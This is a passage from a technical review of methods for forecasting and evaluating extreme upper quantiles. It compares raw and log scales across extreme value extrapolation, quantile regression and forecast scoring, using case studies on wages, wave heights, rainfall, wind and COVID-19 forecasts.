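Hong also modelled the annual medical spending of 18,197 American adults, fitting the models to 10,000 of them and testing on the rest. About 17% of people in the survey had no spending, so Hong added 1 to every value and did not estimate the lower quantiles. The estimated λ was close to 0.3 at every level from 50% to 95%, which gives a transformation between a log and a square root. In the test group, 8.4% of people in poor health spent more than the 95% quantile from the model with a single set of slopes. The figure was 3.7% for the location-scale model and 4.8% for separate fits at each level, which had enough data here to do well.

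Autoregressive transformation models allow a wider range of transformations than the power family. In *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasts with Autoregressive Transformation Models*, Rügamer, Baumann and colleagues (2021) estimate a flexible increasing function h, built from polynomials, together with the forecasting equation. They apply h to both current and past values, and assume that the transformed series follows an autoregression with errors from a simple distribution such as the normal. If the series is multiplicative, the estimated h should be close to a logarithm.

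They tested this by simulating autoregressive series and exponentiating them. They fitted the transformation model to the exponentiated data alone and an ordinary autoregression to the original series. With 200 observations and four lags, the mean squared error of the coefficients was 0.0065 for the transformation model and 0.0046 for the ordinary one. With 800 observations, the errors were 0.0018 and 0.0013. Learning the logarithm from the data therefore makes the estimates somewhat less accurate, but the model still recovers the process.

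On each of five sets of real series, including electricity use, tourism and exchange rates, the transformation model had a better log score than automatically selected ARIMA models. The log score is the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, so it measures the fit of the whole distribution and does not test the upper quantiles separately. The polynomials also cover a fixed interval, and few observations determine the shape of h near the interval's upper end. A forecaster who needs a quantile near or above the largest past value still has to assume how the transformation continues.

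## Extreme quantiles: extrapolating from either scale

Direct fits on either scale have few observations in the far upper tail. In a sample of 2,000, only one observation is expected to lie above the 99.95% quantile. A forecaster who needs such a quantile has to estimate a lower one that the data can support and extrapolate from it. Extrapolation requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, and making that assumption on logs instead of raw values can change a 99% quantile by more than a quarter.

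### From an intermediate quantile to an extreme one

*High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (Tang, Wang and Li, 2024) distinguishes intermediate from extreme quantiles by n(1 − τ), the number of observations expected above the quantile. As the sample grows and τ approaches 100%, this number keeps growing for an intermediate quantile but stays small or shrinks to zero for an extreme one. With 2,000 observations, 200 should lie above the 90% quantile, so a forecaster can treat it as intermediate and estimate it by any of the usual methods.

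Extreme value theory provides the extension. Let u be a high threshold, such as the 90% quantile. Under weak conditions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed u approximately follow the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD), whatever the distribution looks like below u:

P(Y − u > z, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β measures the typical size of an excess in the units of the series. The tail index ξ determines how slowly the tail thins out. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent −1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−z/β), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no outcome can exceed u + β/|ξ|. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) compare the result to the central limit theorem, which likewise gives one limiting shape for many distributions.

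Solving for the quantile, with τ₀ as the level of the threshold, gives

Q(τ) = u + (β/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

Suppose the 90% quantile is 200, ξ is 0.25 and β is 50. Moving from 90% to 99% makes an exceedance ten times rarer, so the bracket is 10^0.25 − 1 = 0.778, and the 99% quantile is 200 + (50/0.25) × 0.778 = 356. The same calculation gives a 99.9% quantile of 632.

The further the forecaster extrapolates, the more ξ matters. If ξ were 0.35 instead of 0.25, the 99% quantile would rise by 6%, the 99.9% quantile by 22% and the 99.99% quantile by 48%. Only the observations above the threshold help to estimate ξ. A lower threshold provides more of them, but the GPD may then fit badly.

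### Estimating the tail index from logs

For a power-law tail there is a simpler method, which works on logs. Since a power law in Y is an exponential tail in log Y, the average amount by which log Y exceeds log u equals ξ. The Hill estimator is the sample version of this average. It takes the k largest observations, divides each by the next largest observation after them, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. The Weissman estimator then multiplies the threshold by a power of the increase in rarity:

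Q(τ) = u × (k/(n(1 − τ)))^ξ.

Suppose the five largest of 40 observations are 450, 300, 250, 220 and 200. With k = 4, the threshold is 200, and the logs of the ratios of the four larger values to it are 0.811, 0.405, 0.223 and 0.095, which average 0.384. For the 99% quantile, k/(n(1 − τ)) is 4/0.4 = 10, so the estimate is 200 × 10^0.384, or 484, which is above the largest observation.

Four observations are far too few for this. The standard error of the Hill estimator is roughly ξ/√k, or 0.19 here, and moving ξ down or up by one standard error gives quantiles of 311 and 753. With 100 observations above the threshold and ξ = 0.25, the standard error is 0.025, and moving ξ by that much changes the 99% quantile by about 6% and the 99.9% quantile by about 12%.

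The Hill estimator is always positive, so a forecaster who uses it has assumed a power-law tail. The estimate also depends on where zero lies. Adding 100 to all five values above lowers it from 0.384 to 0.278, whereas a GPD fit would give the same ξ because the excesses have not changed. The Hill and Weissman estimators are therefore log-scale methods, even when a forecaster applies them to untransformed data.

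### Adding an excess or multiplying by a factor

In the example with a 90% quantile of 200, the Weissman estimator with ξ = 0.25 gives 200 × 10^0.25 = 356, the same as the GPD formula. The two agree exactly because β equals ξ × u, which makes the GPD a pure power law above the threshold.

When β has another value, the two routes give different quantiles. Wadsworth and colleagues approximate how a transformation changes the tail index, which for logs amounts to subtracting β/u. If β is 80 instead of 50, the tail index on logs is about 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, and the scale parameter on logs is 0.4. Extrapolating on the log scale then gives a 99% quantile of 436, compared with 449 on the raw scale. The 99.9% quantiles are 756 and 892, respectively.

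The two scales differ more when a forecaster uses the same tail parameters for several groups, which is tempting because each group has few extreme observations. Under the formulas of Gnecco and colleagues, this adds the same excess to each group's intermediate quantile on the raw scale, but multiplies each intermediate quantile by the same factor on the log scale. The table applies the tail from the example (ξ = 0.25 and β = 50 on the raw scale, or an exponential tail with mean 0.25 on the log scale) to a second group whose 90% quantile is 400.

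| | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group, either route | 200 | 356 | 632 |
| Second group, adding the excess | 400 | 556 | 832 |
| Second group, multiplying by the factor | 400 | 711 | 1,265 |

If the second group's tail is twice as wide, 2.7% of its outcomes exceed 556, not the intended 1%. If its tail is no wider than the original group's, only 0.23% exceed 711. A raw-scale forecaster can also arrive at 711 by estimating a separate β of 100 for the second group. The choice of scale matters most when the forecaster lacks the data to estimate β separately.

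Intervals built from past forecast errors, whether additive or multiplicative, are also limited by how few errors fall in the tail. With 99 past errors, the largest can set a limit at the 99% level but no higher. *Extreme conformal prediction* reaches higher levels by fitting a GPD to the tail of the errors.

### US wages on both scales

Gnecco and colleagues tested both routes on real data with their extremal random forest. The method first uses a quantile forest to estimate an intermediate quantile, here at the 80% level. It then fits a GPD for each new case, giving more weight to the excesses of similar past cases. Because estimates of ξ are noisy, a penalty pulls them towards a common value.

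The data came from the 1980 US census and covered 65,023 black and white men aged 40 to 49. The task was to predict high quantiles of weekly wages from age, education and race, with ten columns of random numbers added to make the relevant predictors harder to find. The competing methods were the one from *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021), which uses boosted trees to predict the GPD parameters, a plain quantile forest without extrapolation, and a baseline that used one GPD for everybody but still took each man's 80% quantile from the forest.

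On the raw scale, the estimated tail index was between 0.22 and 0.24 at every level of education. The scale β rose with education and jumped at around 15 to 16 years, when students finish an undergraduate degree. A single β could not represent this, and the baseline did worse than the extremal forest and boosting at high quantile levels. The plain quantile forest did well at 90% but deteriorated quickly above that.

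Gnecco and colleagues repeated the analysis on log wages. The estimated tail index fell close to zero, as it should for the logarithm of a power-law variable, and the estimated scale varied much less between men. After exponentiation, the quantiles from the extremal forest and boosting were close to those fitted on raw wages. The plain forest's quantiles did not change, because its splits and weights did not depend on whether wages were logged. The baseline improved, especially at the highest quantile levels.

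The baseline improved because the tail index on the raw scale becomes the scale parameter on the log scale. Since ξ was about 0.23 for everyone, one exponential tail with a mean near 0.23 could describe all the log wages. Exceeding the 99.5% quantile is 40 times rarer than exceeding the 80% quantile, so under this tail each man's 99.5% quantile is his 80% quantile multiplied by 40^0.23, or 2.3. A man with an 80% quantile of $500 a week gets a 99.5% quantile of about $1,170, and one with $1,000 gets $2,340. The forest's 80% quantiles already reflected the effect of education, so multiplying them extended that effect to the 99.5% quantiles.

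For the test, the researchers divided half of the data into ten parts, fitted the methods to one part at a time, and counted how many men in the other nine earned less than their predicted quantiles. At the 99.5% level, about 146 of the 29,261 men should earn more, and a count between 123 and 170 would be consistent with correct quantiles. Each fit used only about 3,250 men, of whom around 16 should lie above that level, so the test did require extrapolation. But the count pools all the men, so a method could pass with quantiles that are too high for school leavers and too low for graduates. Sharing an additive excess tends to produce this kind of error.

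Gnecco and colleagues recommend flexible methods because the results of these methods hardly depend on the scale. This is sound advice with the thousands of cases available here, but a forecaster with 200 monthly observations can seldom estimate how the tail varies with the predictors, and so faces much the same limitation as the baseline.

### Extending quantile regression into the tail

Linear quantile regression can also supply the intermediate quantiles. Wang, Li and He (2012), in *Estimation of high conditional quantiles for heavy-tailed distributions*, fit it on the raw scale and extrapolate. One version of their approach assumes that each predictor has the same slope at all high quantile levels. The forecaster estimates those slopes, subtracts the predictors' contribution from each outcome, and applies the Hill and Weissman estimators to what remains. The forecaster then adds the contribution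 back to get the forecast.

This method is additive, although it applies a Weissman multiplier to the remainder. If the predictors contribute nothing in one group and 200 in another, and the 90% quantile of the remainder is 200, the 99% quantiles with ξ = 0.25 are 356 and 556. A 2008 method by Chernozhukov and Du also fits straight lines on the raw scale, but it multiplies the whole fitted quantile, which gives 711 for the second group. The scale of the regression therefore does not determine whether the extrapolation is additive or multiplicative.

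In simulations, Wang and colleagues found their extrapolated quantiles more accurate than those from ordinary quantile regression. For daily rainfall around Chicago, their estimates of the chance of heavy rain were more stable. The software version described in R Documentation's *Two-Stage Extreme Conditional Quantile Estimator* also fits untransformed data but lets the tail index depend on the predictors.

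When the tail index varies with a covariate x, extreme quantiles are hard to fit with straight lines on the raw scale. For example, if the τ quantile is (1 − τ)^(−ξ) with ξ = 0.5 + 0.25x, the 99% quantile is 3.2 at x = −1, 10 at x = 0 and 31.6 at x = 1, which is a steep curve. Its logarithm is 4.6 × (0.5 + 0.25x), a straight line. Wang and Li (2013), in *Estimation of Extreme Conditional Quantiles Through Power Transformation*, therefore use a three-stage method that transforms the outcomes before fitting.

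1. Choose the Box-Cox power λ. With a suitable λ, the share of outcomes below the fitted quantile should be close to τ in every region of the predictors, so the forecaster picks the λ with the smallest departures.
2. Fit linear quantile regressions to the transformed outcomes at a series of intermediate levels, and convert the results back to original units.
3. For each set of predictor values, treat these quantiles as if they were the largest observations in a sample, and apply the Hill and Weissman estimators to them.

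The last stage extrapolates by multiplication, whatever the value of λ. The tail index can differ between cases, but its estimates are unstable where data are sparse. Wang and Li provide a test of whether the index varies. If it does not, averaging the estimates over all cases usually gives more accurate quantiles. The function *ThreeStage* reports results with both the case-specific and the averaged estimates, and can shift the outcomes before the transformation if some are negative.

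Wang and Li, in *Estimation of Extreme Conditional Quantiles*, a survey chapter, compared the three-stage method with four others. They simulated 500 samples of 2,000 independent observations from each of four designs:

- A: quantiles linear in two predictors on the raw scale, with a constant tail index.
- B: a Pareto distribution whose tail index is exp(−1 + x).
- C: quantiles linear in two predictors on the log scale, with a tail index of 0.5 + 0.25x, where x is one of the predictors.
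- D: a Fréchet distribution, another heavy-tailed family, whose tail index rises and falls irregularly with x.

The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimated 99% and 99.5% quantiles, in that order. About 20 observations per sample lie above the first and about 10 above the second.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernozhukov and Du, raw-scale lines | 1.28 / 2.30 | 17.0 / 35.2 | 181 / 314 | 2.74 / 4.12 |
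| Three-stage, power-transformed lines | 1.75 / 3.26 | 9.6 / 25.0 | 86 / 181 | 2.79 / 4.27 |
| GPD with parameters that depend on predictors | 3.53 / 9.33 | 12.1 / 23.5 | 109 / 265 | 3.57 / 7.04 |
| Regression for the tail index | 1.78 / 3.63 | 13.3 / 25.0 | 146 / 221 | 2.75 / 4.10 |
| Kernel smoothing, no fixed form | 12.2 / 61.3 | 18.2 / 52.0 | 340 / 1,918 | 1.90 / 4.22 |

Estimating λ when no transformation is needed increases the error. In design A, the three-stage errors are 37% larger than the raw-scale errors at the 99% quantile and 42% larger at 99.5%. Staying on the raw scale when the quantiles are linear on the log scale increases the error more. In design C, the raw-scale errors are 2.1 times the three-stage errors at 99% and 1.7 times at 99.5%. The errors vary so much between samples that the ranking could easily be reversed in any single sample.

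The three-stage method tends to underestimate the quantiles even where its assumptions hold. In design C, the true quantiles average about 170 and 267, and the estimates average 14 and 41 below them, or 8% and 15%. The bias grows as the method extrapolates further. Kernel smoothing, which uses only nearby cases, does best in design D at the 99% level but breaks down in the two designs with two predictors, where few cases are close to any given point.

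When there are many predictors, Tang and colleagues add a penalty that sets most of the regression coefficients to zero. They fit quantiles on the raw scale at a few intermediate levels, estimate the tail index from them, and extrapolate. Fitting at high levels also matters for choosing predictors, because a variable can affect the upper tail without affecting the median.

### Treating the scale as unknown

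Wadsworth and colleagues show that a Box-Cox transformation with power λ multiplies the tail index of a power-law series by λ, so an index of 0.25 becomes 0.5 for squared values, 0.125 for square roots and zero for logs. If the index is zero or negative, no power transformation changes it in the limit, but the estimated index can still change considerably at the finite thresholds used in practice.

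In their North Sea data, for example, the earlier estimates of the 100-year wave height, 14.66 metres from heights and 16.27 metres from squared heights, have 95% intervals of 13.63 to 16.35 metres and 14.51 to 18.92 metres. Engineers have reason to study both quantities, because drag on an offshore platform is proportional to the square of wave height. But the tail index was −0.12 for heights, which suggests that waves have a maximum possible height, and 0.11 for squared heights, which suggests that they do not. The interval for each index excluded zero.

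Wadsworth and colleagues estimate λ together with the tail parameters, so their Bayesian forecast averages over all the scales that the data make plausible. For the waves, these included the raw heights and their squares. The median estimates of the 100-winter and 1,000-winter wave heights rose well into the upper part of the standard model's range. The standard model had understated the uncertainty because it treated the scale as known.

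In one simulation, the researchers squared data from an exact extreme value model, so that λ = 0.5 would undo the transformation. Using all 6,847 observations above a moderate threshold, they estimated λ fairly precisely, at close to 0.5. Of their three analyses, the one using the 1,000 largest observations gave the least information about λ. Far out in the tail, extreme value theory holds approximately on any of these scales, so the observations that suit the theory best are the least informative about which scale to choose.

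Another simulation used 100,000 values from the positive half of a normal distribution. With the scale fixed, the 95% intervals for extreme quantiles missed the true values in two of the three analyses and only just covered them in the third. With λ estimated, the intervals covered the true values in all three, partly because the bias was smaller and partly because the intervals reflected more uncertainty. The best power for a normal tail approaches 2 as the sample grows, so a forecaster who considers only logs and raw values would miss the scale on which this extrapolation works best.

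The extra parameter, λ, is not always worth estimating. When all the data lie far out in a tail with a zero or negative index, Wadsworth and colleagues expect estimating it to increase the mean squared error. They suggest dropping λ if its plausible range is very wide, and they are wary of fixing it at its most likely value because that would hide real uncertainty.

### The tail chosen by the designer

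All four designs in Wang and Li's comparison have power-law tails, which the Hill and Weissman estimators assume. The results might differ for a lognormal series, whose tail index is zero in the limit. The table shows extrapolations from the 90% quantile, 190, of a lognormal distribution with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5. The calculation assumes unlimited data, so the errors come only from the assumed shape of the tail. The GPD fits match the mean and standard deviation of the excesses.

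| | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantile | 320 | 469 | 642 |
| GPD fitted to raw values | 321 | 469 | 636 |
| GPD fitted to logs | 322 | 463 | 595 |
| Hill and Weissman | 327 | 565 | 974 |

The Weissman estimate is too high by 2% at the 99% level, 20% at 99.9% and 52% at 99.99%. Both GPD fits are accurate up to 99.9% because they can adapt their tail index, which is 0.05 for the raw values and −0.16 for the logs. Here extrapolating from the raw scale works better than from the log scale, even though the logs are exactly normal. In the US wage data, where the tail was close to a power law, logs were the better scale for a shared tail.

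A simulation's result can also depend on how the tail varies between cases. In the simulation by Gnecco and colleagues mentioned earlier, the outcome follows a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and one predictor doubles its spread. The true 99.95% quantile is 8.6 in one half of the cases and 17.2 in the other. The baseline that fits one GPD to all cases did badly because it added the same excess in both halves. Multiplying the 80% quantile by a single factor would have been exactly right, since doubling the spread doubles that quantile too. If the predictor had shifted every outcome by a fixed amount, adding the same excess, not multiplying, would have been right.

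Simulations are still the only way to measure errors at the 99.95% level directly, because the true quantile is known. They can reveal bias that persists when a method's assumptions hold, as in design C, and measure the error caused by a particular wrong assumption. They cannot establish which tail the distribution of river flows or share prices has. Engelke and colleagues point out that data carry no information about regions without observations, so any guarantee there needs further assumptions. A forecaster can make the comparison more relevant by simulating from several tails that fit the observed series about equally well, such as a lognormal and a power law, and measuring the error in each method's extreme quantiles under every tail.

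## How upper quantiles are tested, and how the scoring scale changes the ranking

The true quantile of a real series is unknown, so a forecaster has to judge a 97.5% or 99% forecast by the outcomes that followed it. Counting the outcomes above the forecast tests whether it is at the stated level, and scores rank competing forecasts. Both methods have little relevant data, and most scores also depend on whether they are computed in original units or in logs.

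### Counting exceedances

If a forecaster issues 200 independent and correct forecasts of the 97.5% quantile, 5 outcomes will exceed them on average. The standard deviation of this count is √(200 × 0.025 × 0.975), or 2.2. The count will be 0 in 0.6% of cases and 11 or more in 1.3%, so a two-sided test at the 5% level accepts any count from 1 to 10.

Such a test often misses large errors. If 5% of outcomes exceed the forecasts, twice the intended share, the test rejects the forecasts only 42% of the time. In the earlier example, where the forecaster assumes normal log errors but they are Laplace, 3.1% of outcomes exceed the forecast 97.5% quantile. Detecting that error with 80% probability requires more than 5,000 independent forecasts, or about a century of weekly data.

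If 200 forecasts of the 99% quantile are correct, outcomes exceed them twice on average and not at all 13% of the time. Even zero exceedances therefore can't show at the 5% significance level that the forecasts are too high, so a test that counts exceedances would pass infinite forecasts too.

Dependence makes the shortage worse. When a forecaster forecasts four weeks ahead every week, the forecast periods overlap and a single surge can cause several exceedances. If exceedances always came in runs of four, the standard deviation of the count would double to 4.4. Pooling many countries or rivers adds cases, but it adds less information than the same number of independent cases would, because neighbours often share the same epidemic wave or storm.

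### Two scores for whole forecasts

Scores also use the size of each miss. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast distribution F with the outcome y at every possible value x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. It equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. For a forecast that consists of a single value, it is the absolute error.

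The weighted interval score (WIS) approximates the CRPS when the forecaster reports only K quantiles:

WIS = (2/K) × the sum of the pinball losses at the K levels.

The interval score splits into parts for forecast width, overprediction and underprediction. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) discusses such scores for COVID-19 forecasts, because many teams issued intervals and some other scores require a full distribution.

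The top quantiles have little influence on either average. COVID-19 forecasting projects commonly used 23 levels: 1%, 2.5%, every multiple of 5% from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. A correct lognormal forecast with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5 has 95%, 97.5% and 99% quantiles of 228, 266 and 320. Replacing the top two with 228 removes the forecast's tail above that value but raises its expected WIS by only about half a per cent.

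### Why an average score can miss a wrong tail

A score is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that under any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail index can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. They mix the true distribution with a small share λ of a heavier-tailed distribution. However small λ is, the heavier tail dominates far enough out, so the mixture has the wrong tail index. Yet its expected score approaches the best possible score as λ shrinks. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using several scores together does not solve the problem.

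The theorem concerns the limit of the tail, not any fixed quantile. With λ = 0.001, the mixture changes the probability of exceeding the true 99% quantile from 1% to at most 1.1%. Given enough data, pinball loss at the 99% level can still identify that quantile. A good average score is not enough reason to trust the same forecast at the 99.99% level.

Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, give an example with much larger errors. The outcomes follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale 1 and tail index 0.1, and each forecaster multiplies both parameters by some factor. Their formula gives a CRPS of 0.58 for the correct forecast, 0.68 for halving the parameters and 0.79 for doubling them. The score therefore separates the last two, although Taillardat and colleagues write that it cannot separate a forecaster who doubles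 the extreme quantiles from one who halves them, since both score around 0.7. The forecaster who halves the parameters ties exactly with one who multiplies them by 1.63. These two put the 99% quantile at 2.6 and 11.2 respectively, when the true value is 5.8.

Scoring only the occasions when something extreme happened favours forecasters who always predict extremes. A better option is the threshold-weighted CRPS, which keeps every occasion but integrates only over values of x above a threshold, and is still proper. However, Taillardat and colleagues found in a simulation that the ranking of forecasters could change with the threshold, so a forecaster could pick one that favours their own model.

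### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, with two comparisons above a high threshold t. The first is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding it. This occurrence ratio should be close to 1. The other comparison concerns severity. For each outcome y above t, the forecaster calculates

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)),

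which is the position of y within the part of the forecast distribution above t. If the forecasts are right, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the formal definition, both properties must hold in the limit as t rises towards the largest possible outcome. In practice, the forecaster checks a few thresholds.

Suppose the forecast is again lognormal with a median of 100 and σ = 0.5, and the threshold t is 200. The forecast probability of exceeding 200 is 8.3%, so we should expect 83 exceedances in 1,000 such forecasts. If there are 110, the occurrence ratio is 1.33 and the forecasts assign too little probability to values above 200. An outcome of 250 has a position of 0.60. Too many positions close to 1 mean that the forecast tail is too light. The calculation uses only probabilities, so the results are the same on the log scale if the threshold is also logged.

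A forecast can pass one check and fail the other, and it can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in the tail. As with ordinary calibration, a forecast that passes both checks may still be uninformative. Allen and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the checks within groups of similar cases, which leaves even fewer exceedances in each group.

The method was applied to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts and their outcomes, from 112 European stations in 2017 and 2018. Two statistical models corrected the output of a weather model. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has an exponential tail, and the other a generalised extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier one. The logistic model's average CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was clearly too light. A forecaster who chose by average CRPS would have picked the model that was worse for heavy rain.

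The extreme value model did much better in the diagnostic plots, though not in every formal test. The tests rejected its forecasts of the size of exceedances at thresholds of 5 and 10 millimetres, and narrowly rejected its forecasts of their number at 15 millimetres. These tests assume independent cases, but one storm can bring heavy rain to many stations on the same day, so the rejections are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest.

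### Training models for the tail

If the tail has little effect on the average CRPS, a model trained to minimise that average may forecast the tail poorly. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, using three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 British weather stations. They compared a linear model and a neural network, which both assume a normal distribution cut off at zero, with a generative network that produces samples and assumes no particular distribution.

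Training the neural network 100 times on the same data, with different random starting values, produced 100 versions with almost the same CRPS and good overall calibration. These measures did not show that the starting values had affected the upper tail. Above thresholds of 10 and 12.5 metres per second, some versions were reasonably well calibrated and others were badly wrong.

Wessel and colleagues then added a term to the CRPS during training. One version added five times the threshold-weighted CRPS, so that the part of the CRPS above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5% quantile of all wind speeds, counted six times as much as the rest. Another added a penalty for tail miscalibration, measured as the average gap between the tail calibration curve and its ideal. The table shows how results on new data changed compared with training on the CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements.

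| Model | Added term | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.09% |
| Linear | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.77% |
| Neural network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.11% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.12% |
| Generative network | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.15% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −0.98% |

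The weighted CRPS nearly halved tail miscalibration in all three models and barely worsened their CRPS. The direct penalty reduced tail miscalibration further in two of the models but made their ordinary forecasts worse. In the linear model, overall miscalibration almost tripled, though from a low level, and the increase was smaller than the drop in tail miscalibration. When a version of the neural network was already well calibrated in the tail, the added terms could make its tail calibration slightly worse.

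In the linear model and the neural network, two parameters determine the whole distribution, so improving the fit in the tail worsens it in the centre. Giving the tail more weight in the loss changes this trade-off but doesn't correct the misspecified distribution. In the rainfall study, both models were fitted by minimising the plain CRPS, and changing the distribution was enough to improve the tail. A forecaster with a light-tailed model should probably try another distribution or scale before changing the loss. Wessel and colleagues had too little data to study much higher thresholds.

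### Scoring on the log scale

A forecaster can also compute the CRPS or WIS from the logs of the outcome and of every forecast quantile. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend doing this alongside the usual scores. The score is still proper, whichever scale the model was fitted on, because any fixed, strictly increasing transformation only redefines the quantity to forecast. For pinball loss, the same property lets a log-scale fit target the right quantile.

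Substituting x = exp(u) in the definition of the CRPS shows what changes:

CRPS on logs = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² × (1/x) dx.

Computing the CRPS on logs is equivalent to using a weighted CRPS with weight 1/x, so it gives the upper tail less weight, as fitting on logs does. Wessel and colleagues instead gave the upper tail extra weight.

One of the three reasons Bosse and colleagues give for using the log scale is that, for a single-valued forecast, the absolute difference in logs is close to the relative error. It is closest to the version that divides the error by the average of forecast and outcome, even when the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three.

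Log-scale scores also measure errors in the growth rate. If an epidemic starts from a known count and grows exponentially for t weeks, the error in the log of the forecast is t times the error in the average weekly growth rate. Suppose there are 1,000 cases today and the true growth rate is 0.1 a week, which gives 1,221 cases after two weeks. Forecasters who assume rates of −0.1 and 0.3 predict 819 and 1,822. Both are off by 0.2 in the growth rate and 0.4 in the log count, but their errors in cases are about 400 and 600. Raw-scale scoring therefore penalises overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount.

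The third reason is that logs can even out the scores between small and large values. If a correct forecast is approximately normal with standard deviation s, its expected CRPS is s/√π, or about 0.56 × s. When s is 20% of the mean, the expected score is 11.3 at a mean of 100 and 1,128 at a mean of 10,000. On the log scale, it is about 0.113 in both cases. For Poisson counts, logs overcorrect and give small counts higher scores, while taking square roots evens out the scores.

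### The European COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales on forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from many research teams. They used seven models that forecast cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead in 32 locations, over 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022. Each forecast consisted of the 23 quantiles described above. Because some counts were zero, they added 1 to every forecast and outcome before taking logs.

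In a regression of the WIS on the median forecast, raw-scale scores grew in proportion to the median raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89, depending on the horizon and whether the target was cases or deaths. If the power were 1, taking logs would even out the scores across levels exactly. For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the fitted power of 0.877 implies that the raw-scale score is about 3,200 times as high at a median of 100,000 as at a median of 10. On the log scale, the expected scores differed by a factor of about 2, and small counts scored worse.

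Bosse and colleagues found that models ranked in much the same order on both scales for any single forecast target. The rankings differed noticeably when they averaged scores over locations and weeks, and differed more at longer horizons. Raw-scale averages mostly reflected performance in large countries and around peaks, where models that predicted a continued rise overshot by huge numbers. The log scale gave a larger penalty for failing to predict an upswing from a low level.

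The hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, came first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, the ILM-EKF model did better against the other models on the log scale, which penalized its overshoots less. The hub's simple baseline model did worse on the log scale because its intervals often reached down to zero, which made them very wide in relative terms.

Before scoring, Bosse and colleagues removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies. They also removed a few forecasts that agreed extremely poorly with the data, fewer than 0.2% for each model, because these dominated the averages. They advise against removing such forecasts in a regular evaluation. An extremely high upper quantile can cause such poor agreement, so the comparison may understate how much the choice of scale matters in practice.

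### The constant in the scores

Adding a constant *a* before scoring changes only how much each error counts, whereas adding it before fitting can change the forecast itself, as the table of zeros and sticking gauges showed. Bosse and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the constant makes little difference to values above 5*a* and a negligible difference to values above 50*a*. For example, an upper quantile of 2,000 and an outcome of 1,000 differ by 0.693 in logs whether *a* is 0 or 1.

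Low values are much more sensitive to a. If the 2.5% quantile is 0 and the outcome is 20, their logs differ by 9.9 with a = 0.001, 3.0 with a = 1 and 1.1 with a = 10. In the hub data, a = 0.001 gave the smallest locations the most weight in the overall average. With a equal to ten times the median count, the weights closely resembled those on the raw scale. Bosse and colleagues suggest plotting the average score by location for several values of a and choosing the one whose weights match the user's priorities. A team entering a competition should know a in advance, since it affects which errors are penalized most.

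### What the scale does to the choice of model

The next table shows how much errors in the top of a forecast increase the expected WIS on each scale. The errors are changes to only the 97.5% and 99% quantiles of the correct lognormal forecast, which has a median of 100 and σ = 0.5. The WIS uses the hub's 23 quantile levels and no added constant.

| Change to the 97.5% and 99% quantiles | Raw-scale WIS | Log-scale WIS |
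|---|---|---|
| Both lowered to the 95% quantile | +0.55% | +0.25% |
| Both doubled | +2.4% | +0.6% |
| Both multiplied by 10 | +27% | +2.6% |
| Both multiplied by 100 | +302% | +5.3% |

On the raw scale, the penalty for a quantile that is far too high grows in proportion to the quantile, while on the log scale it grows only with the quantile's logarithm. If a model multiplies its top two quantiles by 100 in one forecast out of every hundred, its average score gets 3% worse on the raw scale, which could easily drop it from first place, but only 0.05% worse on the log scale. Models fitted on the log scale are the most likely to produce such quantiles, so they tend to look better when they are also scored on the log scale.

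The levels of the series can also change the ranking. Suppose two models forecast a region with about 100 cases a week and another with about 10,000. Model A has log-scale scores of 0.10 in the small region and 0.20 in the large one, and model B has 0.25 and 0.15. Model A has the better average, at 0.15 against 0.20. Multiplying each score by the region's level gives approximate raw-scale scores of 10 and 2,000 for model A and 25 and 1,500 for model B. Model B has the better raw-scale average, at about 760 against 1,005, because nearly all of each model's average comes from the large region.

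Bracher and colleagues defend the raw scale, arguing that it directs attention to the situations that matter most for public health. An error of 5,000 hospital patients is more serious than an error of 50, even if both are 50% of the total. The argument is strongest when costs are proportional to units. In the earlier stocking example, the shop's cost is proportional to raw-scale pinball loss, so choosing a forecast by its log-scale score could lose the shop more money.

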